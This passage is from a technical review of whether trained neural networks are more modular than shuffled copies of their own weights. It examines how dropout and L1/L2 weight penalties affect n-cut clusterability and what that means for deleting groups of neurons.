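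The experiments have a gap, however. Filan and colleagues compared these networks with shuffles only after pruning. Before pruning, the evidence that memorization matters is just that the average n-cut, 10.09, lay slightly below the untrained range. (They also describe the 1,000-epoch experiment as one without pruning, yet they report results for pruned networks.)

The 2020 version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, reported the same three experiments with four groups instead of 12, and its results were less clear. After 1,000 epochs of unsuccessful training followed by pruning, one of the ten networks trained without dropout and three of the ten trained with it scored below all 320 of their shuffles. The paper called this result somewhat ambiguous. In the 2021 version, none of the 20 networks scored below all of its shuffles. If the 2020 tests used only 32 distinct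 shuffles, it would be unsurprising for one network in ten to score below them all, but three would still be surprising.

The two versions also differ on memorization before pruning. In the 2020 version, the memorizing networks averaged 2.46, slightly above the untrained range of 2.3 to 2.45. So it is unclear whether memorizing makes an unpruned network more clusterable, and the answer may depend on the number of groups. After pruning, all ten networks that memorized without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffles in both versions.

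### Transformers and language models

The weight graph used for MLPs can't be applied directly to a transformer. Each transformer block adds its output to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which every later block takes as input. A neuron in the first layer can therefore influence neurons in any later layer, and no single weight measures the strength of that influence.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) gets around this by treating each MLP block of an image-classifying transformer as its own graph. Before any pruning, the blocks' n-cuts averaged 0.27 below those of shuffled copies.

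In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) clustered one weight matrix at a time and measured the fraction of the total squared weight that lies inside groups. With two groups, a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6, against a chance level they take to be 0.5. They report similar results for the language model Pythia-70m and describe ordinarily trained networks as "highly enmeshed." The 0.6 may still overstate how clusterable these networks are, because an algorithm that searches for a good split will tend to find one above 0.5 even in a random matrix.

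The findings of Filan and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues are compatible. In the MNIST MLPs, an average of 16.5% of a group's edge weight is inside the group, compared with 15.3% in the shuffled copies. The figure would be 8.3% for twelve equal groups in a network with equal weights. Filan and colleagues emphasize that 16.5% is more than 15.3%, while Golechha and colleagues emphasize how much weight runs between groups. The weight between groups matters more to someone who hopes to delete a group without harming the rest of the network.

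Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, mapped the connections of whole language models from their weights. The map covers neurons and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. For each component that writes to the residual stream and each later one that reads from it, Wang calculated

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖),

where W is the writer's weight matrix, R is the reader's, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero if the reader ignores everything the writer adds. If the two had random orientations, C² would average 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. This baseline resembles shuffling in one respect, since it keeps the strengths of each component's weights and randomizes only how the two components line up.

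In seven trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, between 70% and 89% of the pairs of attention heads were coupled more strongly or more weakly than chance would predict, by more than two standard deviations. In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs differed that much in each direction. Wang also found, in snapshots from the training of two models, that the unusually strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps and the unusually weak ones developed later.

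But a graph can have many strong connections without splitting into groups. To look for groups, Wang selected 1,051 connections that were unusually strong for their type among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. A community-finding algorithm divided most of the heads into five groups. Each group spanned at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so the groups aren't just blocks of consecutive layers. The division was stable across ten runs of the algorithm. However, such algorithms also find groups in random graphs, so the division alone doesn't show that the heads are more modular than expected by chance.

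Connections between neurons are sparser. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs in which one neuron could pass information to another through the residual stream. Wang found 140,927 pairs with a C of at least 0.2, while random orientation would produce about 14. These pairs are about 0.02% of the total, and most of the rest are close to chance. Wang's five communities contain only heads, so we can't tell from them whether the neurons form groups.

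Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, tested neurons for modularity in a language model of their own unusual design. They multiplied two of its trained matrices to get a connection weight for every pair of neurons, kept only the largest positive weights, and calculated Q for the resulting graph. Over a wide range of cutoffs, Q stayed well above zero, while it fell to about zero for random graphs and for products of random matrices. However, the model has only 24 million parameters, and the modularity result comes from one matrix, covering 8,192 neurons, that they chose as representative.

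Other recent work on language models groups neurons by what they do rather than by their weights. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links two neurons if they are often among the most important for the same prompts. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) links units whose activations rise and fall together across 1,000 text samples. Such groups may be more useful for finding a capability. But two neurons can be active together without a strong connection between them, so these studies don't measure clusterability in the sense used here.

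No published study appears to compare the n-cut of a whole standard language model with that of shuffled copies, so whether such models are more clusterable than random ones is an open question.

### What "more clusterable than random" means

Relative clusterability describes how a network's weights are arranged, as tested with one algorithm and a fixed number of groups. A network can be relatively clusterable without having well-separated groups. The 2020 paper describes its trained networks as "rather monolithic," even though many of them scored below all their shuffles.

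Clusterability also doesn't imply that each group has a distinct function. The networks that memorized random noise were trained on labels that followed no rule, so their task had no natural parts such as recognizing curves or telling shoes from shirts. After pruning, these networks were still 0.41 below their shuffles, a slightly larger gap than for pruned networks trained without dropout on MNIST (0.30) or Fashion-MNIST (0.35). A network can therefore be as clusterable as a working digit classifier without having any ability that a person would recognize and want to remove.

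## Dropout

Two research groups predicted that dropout would make networks less modular, with neurons that are harder to sort into distinct groups, but both measured the opposite. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* argued that a neuron can't rely on a few neurons in the previous layer when dropout may switch off any of them, so it should place some weight on many neurons. Lange and colleagues expected dropout to leave each function "spread out" over many neurons.

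### The effect on the weight graph

Filan and colleagues trained five networks with dropout and five without for each combination of design and dataset. They calculated n-cuts just before the pruning phase and at the end of it. The dropout rate was 0.5 in the MLPs and 0.25 in the convolutional layers of the small CNNs, and it varied by layer in the VGGs. The table shows average n-cuts, with those for shuffled copies in parentheses. The last column shows how many networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies.

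| Network and dataset | Stage | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout | Below all shuffles, without / with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Before pruning | 10.02 (10.17) | 9.97 (10.30) | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | After pruning | 8.88 (9.18) | 8.35 (9.25) | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Before pruning | 9.88 (10.08) | 9.70 (10.05) | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | After pruning | 8.69 (9.03) | 8.11 (9.13) | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
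| Small CNN, MNIST | Before pruning | 10.69 (10.67) | 10.69 (10.70) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | After pruning | 10.46 (10.03) | 10.27 (10.07) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Before pruning | 10.64 (10.67) | 10.62 (10.65) | 1 of 5 / 2 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | After pruning | 10.38 (10.06) | 9.97 (9.95) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Before pruning | 8.19 (3.82) | 8.84 (8.28) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
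| VGG, CIFAR-10 | After pruning | 8.13 (3.60) | 6.34 (7.98) | 0 of 5 / 5 of 5 |

The effect is clearest in the pruned MLPs. On MNIST, dropout lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 8.35 while the shuffled copies stayed near 9.2, so the gap between the networks and their shuffles tripled, from 0.30 to 0.90. The crossing share fell from 74% to 70%. The results on Fashion-MNIST were nearly the same. Dropout also lowered test accuracy, by half a percentage point on MNIST and nearly three points on Fashion-MNIST.

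Before pruning, the results are less consistent. Dropout barely changed the n-cut of the MNIST networks, and the gap grew mainly because the shuffled copies scored higher. This suggests that dropout made the weights more equal in size, which by itself makes a network less clusterable, but also arranged them in a way that slightly more than offset this effect. On Fashion-MNIST, the n-cut fell by 0.19 and the shuffled score hardly changed.

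The 2020 paper also tested MLPs on a harder task, classifying small grayscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and they got only about 42% of the test images right. With four groups and no dropout, one of the ten pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout at a rate of 0.2, nine of the ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, which is too many to be chance even if each test used only 32 distinct shuffles. The average n-cut fell from 2.06 without dropout to 1.84 with it, while the shuffles averaged 2.00 in both cases. At a rate of 0.5, the networks failed to learn.

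Dropout also changes which connections survive pruning. In pruned MLPs trained with dropout, Filan and colleagues found that shuffling only the surviving weights gave much lower n-cuts than shuffling all the weights, so the pattern of surviving connections was itself quite clusterable.

In the small CNNs, dropout had almost no effect on the n-cut before pruning. After pruning, the networks trained with dropout had n-cuts 0.2 lower on MNIST and 0.4 lower on Fashion-MNIST, but this only brought them closer to their shuffled copies. None of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies.

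The VGGs show the largest effect, but only after pruning. Before pruning, the networks trained with dropout had an average score of 8.84 (lower is better), which is worse than their shuffled copies and the untrained range of 8.45 to 8.63. After pruning, they averaged 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the shuffled copies, and all five networks scored below every shuffled copy. Adding an L2 penalty to dropout gave an average of 6.14, with four of the five networks below every shuffled copy.

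Dropout also raised the VGGs' shuffled scores from under 4 to around 8. If a few very large weights caused the low scores without dropout, dropout seems to prevent such weights, and the comparison with shuffles becomes more informative for these networks.

When trained on random-noise images that no network could learn, pruned MLPs were as clusterable as their shuffles, with or without dropout. On a smaller set that networks without dropout could memorize, dropout held average training accuracy to 21% and reduced the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffles from 0.41 to 0.16.

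However, a lower n-cut doesn't have to come with a better solution. In another experiment, MLPs had to count white vertical lines in an image. After pruning, the n-cut was 6.85 with dropout and 7.36 without. The networks trained with dropout got 91% of the training images right but only 30% of the test images, while those trained without it got all the test images right. Filan and colleagues doubt that results from such an artificial task generalize.

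### Neurons that behave alike

Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by what they do instead of by their weights, using Q as the score. Their main experiment covered 270 MLPs trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings: 14 dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.70, nine strengths of L2 penalty and seven of L1. They discarded 21 networks whose test accuracy was below 80%.

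To calculate Q, they needed a number for how similar any two neurons in a layer are. They tried four definitions:

- **Covariance:** how far the two activations rise and fall together across test images.
- **Input sensitivity:** how far small changes to the same pixels affect both neurons.
- **Output sensitivity:** how far small changes to the two neurons shift the ten class scores in the same pattern.
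- **Loss curvature:** how far one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other neuron's activation (the second derivative of the loss with respect to both).

The first two definitions concern what drives a neuron ("upstream"), and the last two concern what the neuron affects ("downstream"). All four ignore signs, so two neurons that always do the opposite of each other count as similar. Each definition also has a normalized version, which divides the similarity Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ) so that a few highly variable neurons cannot dominate. For each layer and each of the resulting eight measures, Lange and colleagues searched for the grouping with the highest Q. The search could use any number of groups but rarely used more than six.

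They had predicted that dropout would lower Q, an L2 penalty would hardly change it, an L1 penalty would raise it, and the eight measures would broadly agree. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, and its effect was clearest for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The L2 penalty also raised Q, while the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect.

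In the journal version of the paper, Lange and colleagues repeated the experiment with wider and deeper networks. With 256 neurons per layer, dropout still raised Q, but its advantage over the weight penalties was much smaller. With five layers of 64 neurons, its advantage on the upstream measures was larger than in the original networks. The increase was greatest in the early layers for upstream measures and in the later layers for downstream measures.

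Q can rise because a layer splits into more groups or because the groups become more distinct. Dropout hardly changed the number of groups, so they must have become more distinct. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout made the neurons within each group behave like near-copies, perhaps so that when one is silenced, another can supply the same information. They add that this redundancy has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module, and suggest that it may also explain the lower n-cuts that Filan and colleagues found.

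This redundancy account is plausible, but Q alone doesn't establish it. Groups also become more distinct if neurons in different groups grow less alike, even if nothing changes within each group. In that case dropout would be separating functions, which would be much more useful for removing one of them.

The fourth failed prediction also matters for removal. Upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings of neurons, and so did downstream measures, but the two families' groupings were very different from each other, including in the wider and deeper networks. Lange and colleagues also tested whether groupings that look different might be almost equally good, by calculating the Q of one measure's best grouping under another measure, and found that the two families still differed.

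For instance, two neurons might both respond to a horizontal stroke at the top of a digit, with one raising the score for 7 and the other lowering the score for 0. An upstream measure would group them together, but a downstream measure might not. Training made the upstream and downstream groupings only slightly more similar. If groups consisted of exact copies, with the same inputs and effects, both kinds of measure should group them together. So the neurons in a group are probably partial copies that carry similar information but pass it on differently.

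### Why dropout favors copies

A calculation for a single linear neuron shows why copies help. Suppose the neuron has inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ. Dropout silences each input with probability p and divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p. During training, the neuron's output is

ŷ = w₁x₁m₁/(1 − p) + … + wₙxₙmₙ/(1 − p),

where each mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The average of mᵢ/(1 − p) is 1, so the average output is the ordinary sum of the wᵢxᵢ. The variance of mᵢ is p(1 − p), so the variance of mᵢ/(1 − p) is p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p). The inputs drop out independently, so their variances add up, and the output's variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of wᵢ²xᵢ².

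If the target is y and the loss is the squared error, the expected loss is the squared error of the average output plus this variance:

(y − Σwᵢxᵢ)² + (p/(1 − p)) × Σwᵢ²xᵢ².

On average, then, dropout on this neuron acts as a penalty on the squared weight times the squared input. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1, and at a rate of 0.2 it is 0.25.

Now suppose two of the inputs are identical, both equal to x. The average output depends only on the total weight on them, W = w₁ + w₂, so training can divide W between them in any way without changing the prediction. The penalty does change, because

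w₁² + w₂² = W²/2 + (w₁ − w₂)²/2.

The penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, where it is half what it would be if one input carried all the weight. With n identical inputs, sharing the weight equally reduces the penalty to 1/n of that value. The previous layer is trained on the same loss, so training also favors making that layer produce copies.

The 2020 paper was therefore right that, for a single neuron, dropout favors many small weights over a few large ones. But spreading weight helps only among inputs that carry the same information, because weight on an unrelated input adds to the penalty without improving the prediction. Dropout should therefore produce strong connections to every copy of a useful signal and weak ones to everything else, which could show up as groups in the weight graph. Because the penalty squares the weights, it also penalizes any single huge connection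 heavily, which fits the change in the VGGs' shuffled scores.

Copying can make a network relatively clusterable without changing how it divides up its work. For example, suppose a network has two layers of two neurons each, with weight 1 on the connections a1–b1 and a2–b2 and weight 0.25 on the other two. Splitting it into a1 and b1, and a2 and b2, gives an n-cut of 0.4. The four weights can be arranged in six ways, and two of them allow an n-cut that low, so a third of shuffles would match it.

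If we then replace every neuron with two copies and halve the weights to keep the signals the same, each original weight appears four times. The corresponding split still has an n-cut of 0.4, but only 18 of the 12,870 possible arrangements match it, or about one in 715. The copied network would score below all 50 of its shuffles more than nine times out of ten, and the original would almost never do so, even though both networks compute the same thing in the same way. The shuffle test therefore can't show whether dropout separated functions or just duplicated neurons.

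### Copying and separation in later work

Several later papers point to copying. In *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022), Zhang and Xu found that dropout promotes condensation, in which neurons' incoming weights line up in the same direction. Suppose one ReLU neuron receives a total input z and another receives cz, where c is positive. If their outgoing weights are v₁ and v₂, together they contribute

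v₁ReLU(z) + v₂ReLU(cz) = (v₁ + cv₂)ReLU(z).

A single neuron could replace both, so a condensed network is equivalent to a narrower one. Zhang and Xu studied curve fitting and image classification, with ReLU and tanh neurons. Their result supports the redundancy account more directly than Q does, because it concerns the neurons' weights and doesn't depend on a choice of groups.

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes a method that finds sets of neurons that carry information relevant to a prediction. In an MNIST network, these sets became smaller as the dropout rate rose, and the representation was much less distributed than without dropout. Smaller sets are compatible with redundancy, because if several neurons each carry the whole signal, any one of them is enough, whereas a signal split into pieces has to be read from many neurons at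 once.

Redundancy can also arise without dropout. *Shannon observables* (2025) measures how much of the information about the correct digit is redundant across neurons in MNIST classifiers, some of whose layers had only five neurons. In the standard networks, redundancy rose sharply during the first pass through the data, so a network trained without dropout may also contain overlapping copies.

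If copies take up neurons, fewer neurons are left for other things. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured this using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active components, called features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total feature activation, the number of effective features is

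F = e^H, where H = −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ.

Ten equally active features give F = 10, while two features with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

Bereska and colleagues trained MLPs with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three tasks, in each of which the network had to tell whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by as much as half. The narrowest networks lost the most, as one would expect if redundant copies of features were taking up limited space. But accuracy also fell, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less. The researchers propose redundant encoding as an explanation and describe the analysis as exploratory.

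In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) analyzed a two-layer "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from random inputs. When the number of inputs is very large, training follows equations that can be solved numerically and, in some limits, exactly.

In one case, the student had two hidden neurons and the teacher had one, so both student neurons had to learn the same thing. Each one's weights moved toward the teacher's but also picked up random errors. Without dropout, the two neurons made similar errors because they trained on exactly the same examples. With a dropout rate of 0.32, their errors were more independent and partly canceled out. This improved the network's performance, even though each neuron was less well aligned with the teacher because it took part in fewer updates. So dropout does not make neurons more alike in every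 respect.

Mori and Mignacco also found that dropout above a critical rate prevents specialization. When the student has as many neurons as the teacher and learns slowly and without dropout, each student neuron eventually matches a different teacher neuron. Above the critical rate, every student neuron stays equally aligned with all the teacher neurons, so the whole layer consists of copies of the same mixture. This is close to what Filan et al. and Lange et al. originally expected, but it doesn't match the MNIST results, in which dropout left the number of groups roughly unchanged. The theory also makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the student sees each example only once and that the output weights are fixed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more dropout always produces clearer groups.

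The best evidence that dropout can separate functions comes from Qian and colleagues. Their task combined four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output, so a network could compute them in separate channels. They added random noise to each neuron's activation h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. At α = 0 the noise is the same for every neuron, at α = 1 it resembles the noise in real neurons, and at α = 2 its typical size is proportional to the activation. The networks mixed the four inputs when α was 0, but their connections split into four groups when α was 1 or 2.

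The noise adds an expected error proportional to the sum of each squared outgoing weight times |h|^α. At α = 0 this is an L2 penalty on the weights, which does not depend on whether neurons mix the inputs. At α = 2 it has the same form as the dropout penalty derived above. When Qian and colleagues removed the noise and added the α = 2 term directly to the loss, four groups appeared again. They also found modular connections when they used dropout itself, at a rate of only 0.05.

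Separating unrelated functions reduces the dropout penalty because a mixed network relies on cancellation. Suppose an output should not depend on x₂, but two neurons both carry x₂ and connect to that output with weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so the prediction is correct. When dropout drops only one of them, the other adds an error. The pair contributes 2x₂² to the sum in the dropout penalty, and removing both connections eliminates that contribution. The penalty would therefore favor removing connections between unrelated functions even in a network with no copies.

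When Qian and colleagues changed the task so that two of the four channels had to mix, networks trained with the penalty mixed them in a single layer, either the first or the last depending on the task, and kept the channels apart elsewhere. This would be convenient for someone planning a deletion, since the connections between functions would all be in one layer.

This result has several limits. Multiplicative noise (α = 2) did not produce groups in a linear network, and the penalty had a weaker effect with tanh or sigmoid neurons than with ReLU. The amount of training data needed to find the groups grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. In a small network, stronger noise made the groups clearer but raised the test error. Above all, the task had four independent parts by design, while nobody knows whether recognizing digits has independent parts. The experiment shows that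 dropout can help a network find a division that exists in the task, but not that the groups in the MNIST networks reflect such a division.

Copying and separation can also occur together. In one of Qian and colleagues' simpler experiments, a linear network with 32 hidden neurons had to pass four inputs through unchanged, with only one input active at a time. Under noise with α = 1, all the hidden neurons stayed active and divided into four groups, one for each input. A linear neuron that responds to a single input computes a scaled copy of it, so the neurons in each group were copies of one another up to scale.

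### What copies mean for removal

That last network is the best case for removal because all the copies of an input are in one group. Deleting the group deletes every copy, so the redundancy does no harm, and the other three inputs still get through.

The problem is that neurons outside the deleted group can carry copies of its signal. If ten neurons share a signal equally and the group contains seven of them, deleting the group leaves 30% of the signal. That may be enough for many inputs, since a classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score. Training with dropout makes this more likely because it repeatedly silences some of the copies and adjusts the weights so that the remaining ones are enough.

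*Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) estimates that a network trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 should keep working until about 15–20% of the neurons in a layer fail. This estimate is not well supported. The paper argues that heavier losses produce configurations that rarely or never occurred in training. But at a rate of 0.5, about half the neurons are silent at every training step, so it is a loss of only 15–20% that rarely or never occurs. Tolerance of random failures is also weak evidence that a network can tolerate the deletion of a chosen group of neurons, which might contain every copy of one signal and none of another.

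Whether a group of neurons contains all the copies depends partly on how one defines the group. For removing a behavior, the neurons' effects on the output matter, and the downstream measures capture these. Dropout sharpened the upstream groups most, and Lange and colleagues found that these are largely different from the downstream groups. Deleting all the neurons that respond to a certain pattern could leave behind others that respond to different patterns but produce the same output. The weight graph uses both incoming and outgoing connections, but neither research team compared the graph's clusters with the upstream or downstream groups.

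Redundancy can also make deleting a feature more damaging to the rest of the network. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), cited by Bereska and colleagues, showed that dropout can produce neurons that respond to several unrelated features, because each feature has to be stored in more than one place. In a network with little spare capacity, removing every copy of one feature could also remove neurons that other features depend on.

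Liu and colleagues suspect that dropout leads language models to store several copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to delete, although few large models now use dropout. Any copies that survived a deletion would probably also make relearning easier, since further training could strengthen them instead of starting from nothing.

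## L1 and L2 weight penalties and weight decay

Dropout lowered the n-cut in most of the networks that Filan and colleagues trained. Weight penalties had less consistent effects. Filan and colleagues concluded that these penalties sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable" networks and sometimes remarkably unclusterable ones. They trained the networks using Adam with the penalty in the loss, and tried only one strength of each penalty (5 × 10⁻⁵). Each entry in the table below gives the average n-cut of five networks, with the average for shuffled copies in parentheses.

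| Network and task | Stage | N-cut, no penalty | N-cut, L1 | N-cut, L2 | Below all 50 shuffles, L1 / L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Before pruning | 10.02 | 9.06 (6.50) | 9.64 (9.39) | 0 of 5 / 1 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | After pruning | 8.88 | 10.06 (2.72) | 8.34 (8.60) | 0 of 5 / 3 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Before pruning | 9.88 | 8.41 (7.21) | 9.47 (9.19) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | After pruning | 8.69 | 9.94 (4.59) | 8.52 (8.75) | 0 of 5 / 3 of 5 |
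| Small CNN, MNIST | Before pruning | 10.69 | 10.31 (5.30) | 8.05 (10.25) | 0 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | After pruning | 10.46 | 9.31 (3.05) | 10.75 (9.76) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | Before pruning | 10.64 | 9.98 (7.49) | 9.30 (10.58) | 0 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | After pruning | 10.38 | 10.28 (8.62) | 10.45 (9.98) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Before pruning | 8.19 | 5.29 (2.07) | 8.55 (2.10) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
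| VGG, CIFAR-10 | After pruning | 8.13 | 4.70 (0.74) | 8.70 (1.73) | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| MLP, polynomials | Before pruning | 9.81 | 9.21 (9.28) | 8.12 (9.87) | 3 of 5 / 5 of 5 |
| MLP, polynomials | After pruning | 8.01 | 6.67 (8.47) | 8.44 (9.80) | 5 of 5 / 5 of 5 |

### Lower n-cuts, but even lower shuffled n-cuts

Before pruning, both penalties made the image-classifying MLPs more clusterable in absolute terms. On MNIST, the crossing share fell from 83.5% with no penalty to 80% with L2 and 75.5% with L1, while test accuracy stayed at about 98%. But the shuffled copies' scores fell further, so the trained networks were less clusterable than random arrangements of their own weights.

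Pruning then had opposite effects on the L1 and L2 networks. The L2 networks finished with lower n-cuts than unpenalized ones and slightly lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. The L1 networks became less clusterable than before pruning, and on MNIST their crossing share was 84%, against 23% for their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues say in their summary that neither penalty promotes absolute clusterability after pruning. This is true of L1, but their average n-cuts were lower with L2 than with no penalty.

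The huge L1 gap probably has the same cause as the gap in the VGGs, where shuffling can turn the largest weights into isolated pairs of neurons. For a rough estimate, suppose that each matrix between two layers of 256 neurons contains 100 large weights and that all the other weights are close to zero. Shuffling scatters the large weights over 65,536 positions. A large weight forms an isolated pair if neither of its neurons has another large weight. Between two middle layers, the two neurons have on average about 1.6 other large weights in total, so the probability that they have none is about e^−1.6, or 20%. One matrix would therefore produce about 20 isolated pairs, and 11 are enough to bring the n-cut close to zero at k = 12.

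The large weights in a trained network are unlikely to be scattered like this. A strong connection into a neuron is of little use unless the neuron also has a strong connection out, so large weights should form continuous paths from input to output. If the 100 large weights join ten neurons in one layer to ten in the next, and the paths continue through the same neurons, there are no isolated pairs, and any division of these neurons into several groups cuts many large edges.

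If this explanation is right, the gap of more than seven points in the pruned L1 networks comes mainly from their large weights meeting at the same neurons, and isn't good evidence that L1 destroyed groups that would otherwise have formed. The VGGs trained with L1 also fit this explanation. They had the lowest n-cuts of any VGG in these experiments, but their shuffled copies scored as low as 0.74, which is possible only if nearly every group in the copies is almost isolated.

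### Shrinkage and exact zeros

L1 and L2 penalties change the ratios between weights in different ways, and the n-cut depends only on those ratios. Suppose the data alone would set a weight to c, and the loss rises by (h/2)(w − c)² as the weight w moves away from c. The number h measures how much the loss depends on this weight. With an L2 penalty of (λ/2)w², the total is smallest at

w = hc/(h + λ).

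With an L1 penalty of λ|w|, the best weight has the same sign as c and size

|w| = |c| − λ/h,

or is exactly zero if |c| is smaller than λ/h. For h = 1 and λ = 0.1, L2 changes weights of 1 and 0.05 to 0.91 and 0.045, whereas L1 changes them to 0.9 and 0. In practice, ordinary gradient steps rarely land exactly on zero, so L1 leaves many weights hovering very close to it.

The small example network has weights of 1 inside its two groups and 0.25 between them. If h is the same for every weight, this L2 penalty divides them all by 1.1, which leaves the n-cut at 0.4. The L1 penalty changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.15, which lowers the n-cut to 0.29. A λ above 0.25 would remove the links between the groups.

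In a real network, h differs greatly from one weight to another. With h = 0.01, the same L2 penalty shrinks a weight to an eleventh of its original size, so L2 can also produce many tiny weights and a few large ones. This would explain why the shuffled n-cut of the L2 MLPs on MNIST fell from 10.17 to 9.39. Both penalties act in the same way on weak links between groups and weak links within a group.

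### Adam, AdamW and disconnected neurons

Under Adam, an L2 penalty in the loss has a much more drastic effect on unused weights. Adam moves each weight by roughly

η × (average recent gradient) / (typical size of recent gradients),

where η is the learning rate. If a weight has no influence on the predictions, its only gradient is λw, from the penalty. That gradient appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so λ cancels, and the early steps move the weight toward zero by about η each, however weak the penalty is. (This holds until the gradient is as small as a tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator.) At the learning rate of 0.001 that Filan and colleagues used, an unused weight of 0.05 should all but vanish within a few hundred steps.

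AdamW would multiply the same weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With the same η and λ, the weight would shrink by less than 0.1% over the roughly 9,400 steps that the MNIST networks trained before pruning. The difference is largest for weights that get no gradient from the data. These include weights from pixels that are blank in every image and weights attached to "dead" neurons, whose ReLU outputs zero for every training image. A dead neuron's incoming weights get no such gradient because its ReLU is flat there, and its outgoing weights get none because they multiply an activation of zero.

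Dead neurons could therefore explain the nearly disconnected groups that gave some of the MLPs trained with L2 an n-cut close to zero.

Filan and colleagues, who retrained those networks, do not give an exact cutoff or say how many networks they discarded. This selection raises the averages for L2, and "3 of 5" is not an estimate of how often training with L2 produces a relatively clusterable network.

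Disconnected fragments may also explain the odd results for small CNNs. On MNIST, CNNs trained with L2 had an n-cut of 8.05 before pruning, against 10.25 for their shuffled copies, and all five networks scored below every shuffled copy. After pruning, the n-cut was 10.75, against 9.76 for the shuffled copies, and none of the five scored below every copy. Two or three fragments among the 12 groups would be enough to produce the gap before pruning. Magnitude pruning would then delete the fragments' tiny weights, and since the weight graph leaves out channels without connections, the fragments would disappear from the measurement. The same process could explain why pruning raised the n-cuts of the L1 MLPs.

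The cluster sizes would show whether the low scores come from dead channels, but Filan and colleagues report only the scores. They also describe the retraining only for MLPs, so it is unclear whether the CNN results went through the same selection. Until someone checks, the large L2 effect in unpruned CNNs is weak evidence for modules. If dead channels do explain the low scores, deleting a cluster of these channels would remove nothing the network uses.

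These experiments also barely test AdamW. All the n-cuts above come from networks trained using Adam with the penalty in the loss, and AdamW could produce very different weights, even with the much larger λ that practitioners usually choose for it.

### Balanced neurons

An L2 penalty can also change the n-cut without changing what the network computes. Let u be the list of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights, along with its bias if the penalty covers biases, and let v be the list of its outgoing weights. Multiplying u by a positive number c and dividing v by c leaves the network's function unchanged, but the neuron's share of the penalty becomes proportional to

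c²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/c²,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c⁴ = ‖v‖²/‖u‖². At that value, the incoming and outgoing norms both equal √(‖u‖‖v‖). A network at a minimum of the penalized loss must therefore have equal incoming and outgoing norms at every hidden neuron, since otherwise rescaling a neuron would lower the penalty at no cost.

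Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, derive how quickly a two-layer network reaches this balance under gradient descent with very small steps. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the loss on the data, so the data's effects on ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² are equal. They cancel in the difference, leaving only the decay:

‖v‖² − ‖u‖² at time t = e^(−2λt) × its initial value.

Without weight decay, λ is zero and the initial imbalance persists. The cancellation fails under Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, but any minimum of a loss with an L2 penalty is still balanced. AdamW doesn't guarantee balance, because it doesn't minimize a fixed penalized loss.

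In the example network, rescaling b1 raised the lowest n-cut from 0.4 to about 0.42. It also raised the sum of b1's squared weights from about 2.1 to 17.1. An L2 penalty would therefore push the network back to the balanced version, lowering the n-cut and making the network appear more modular.

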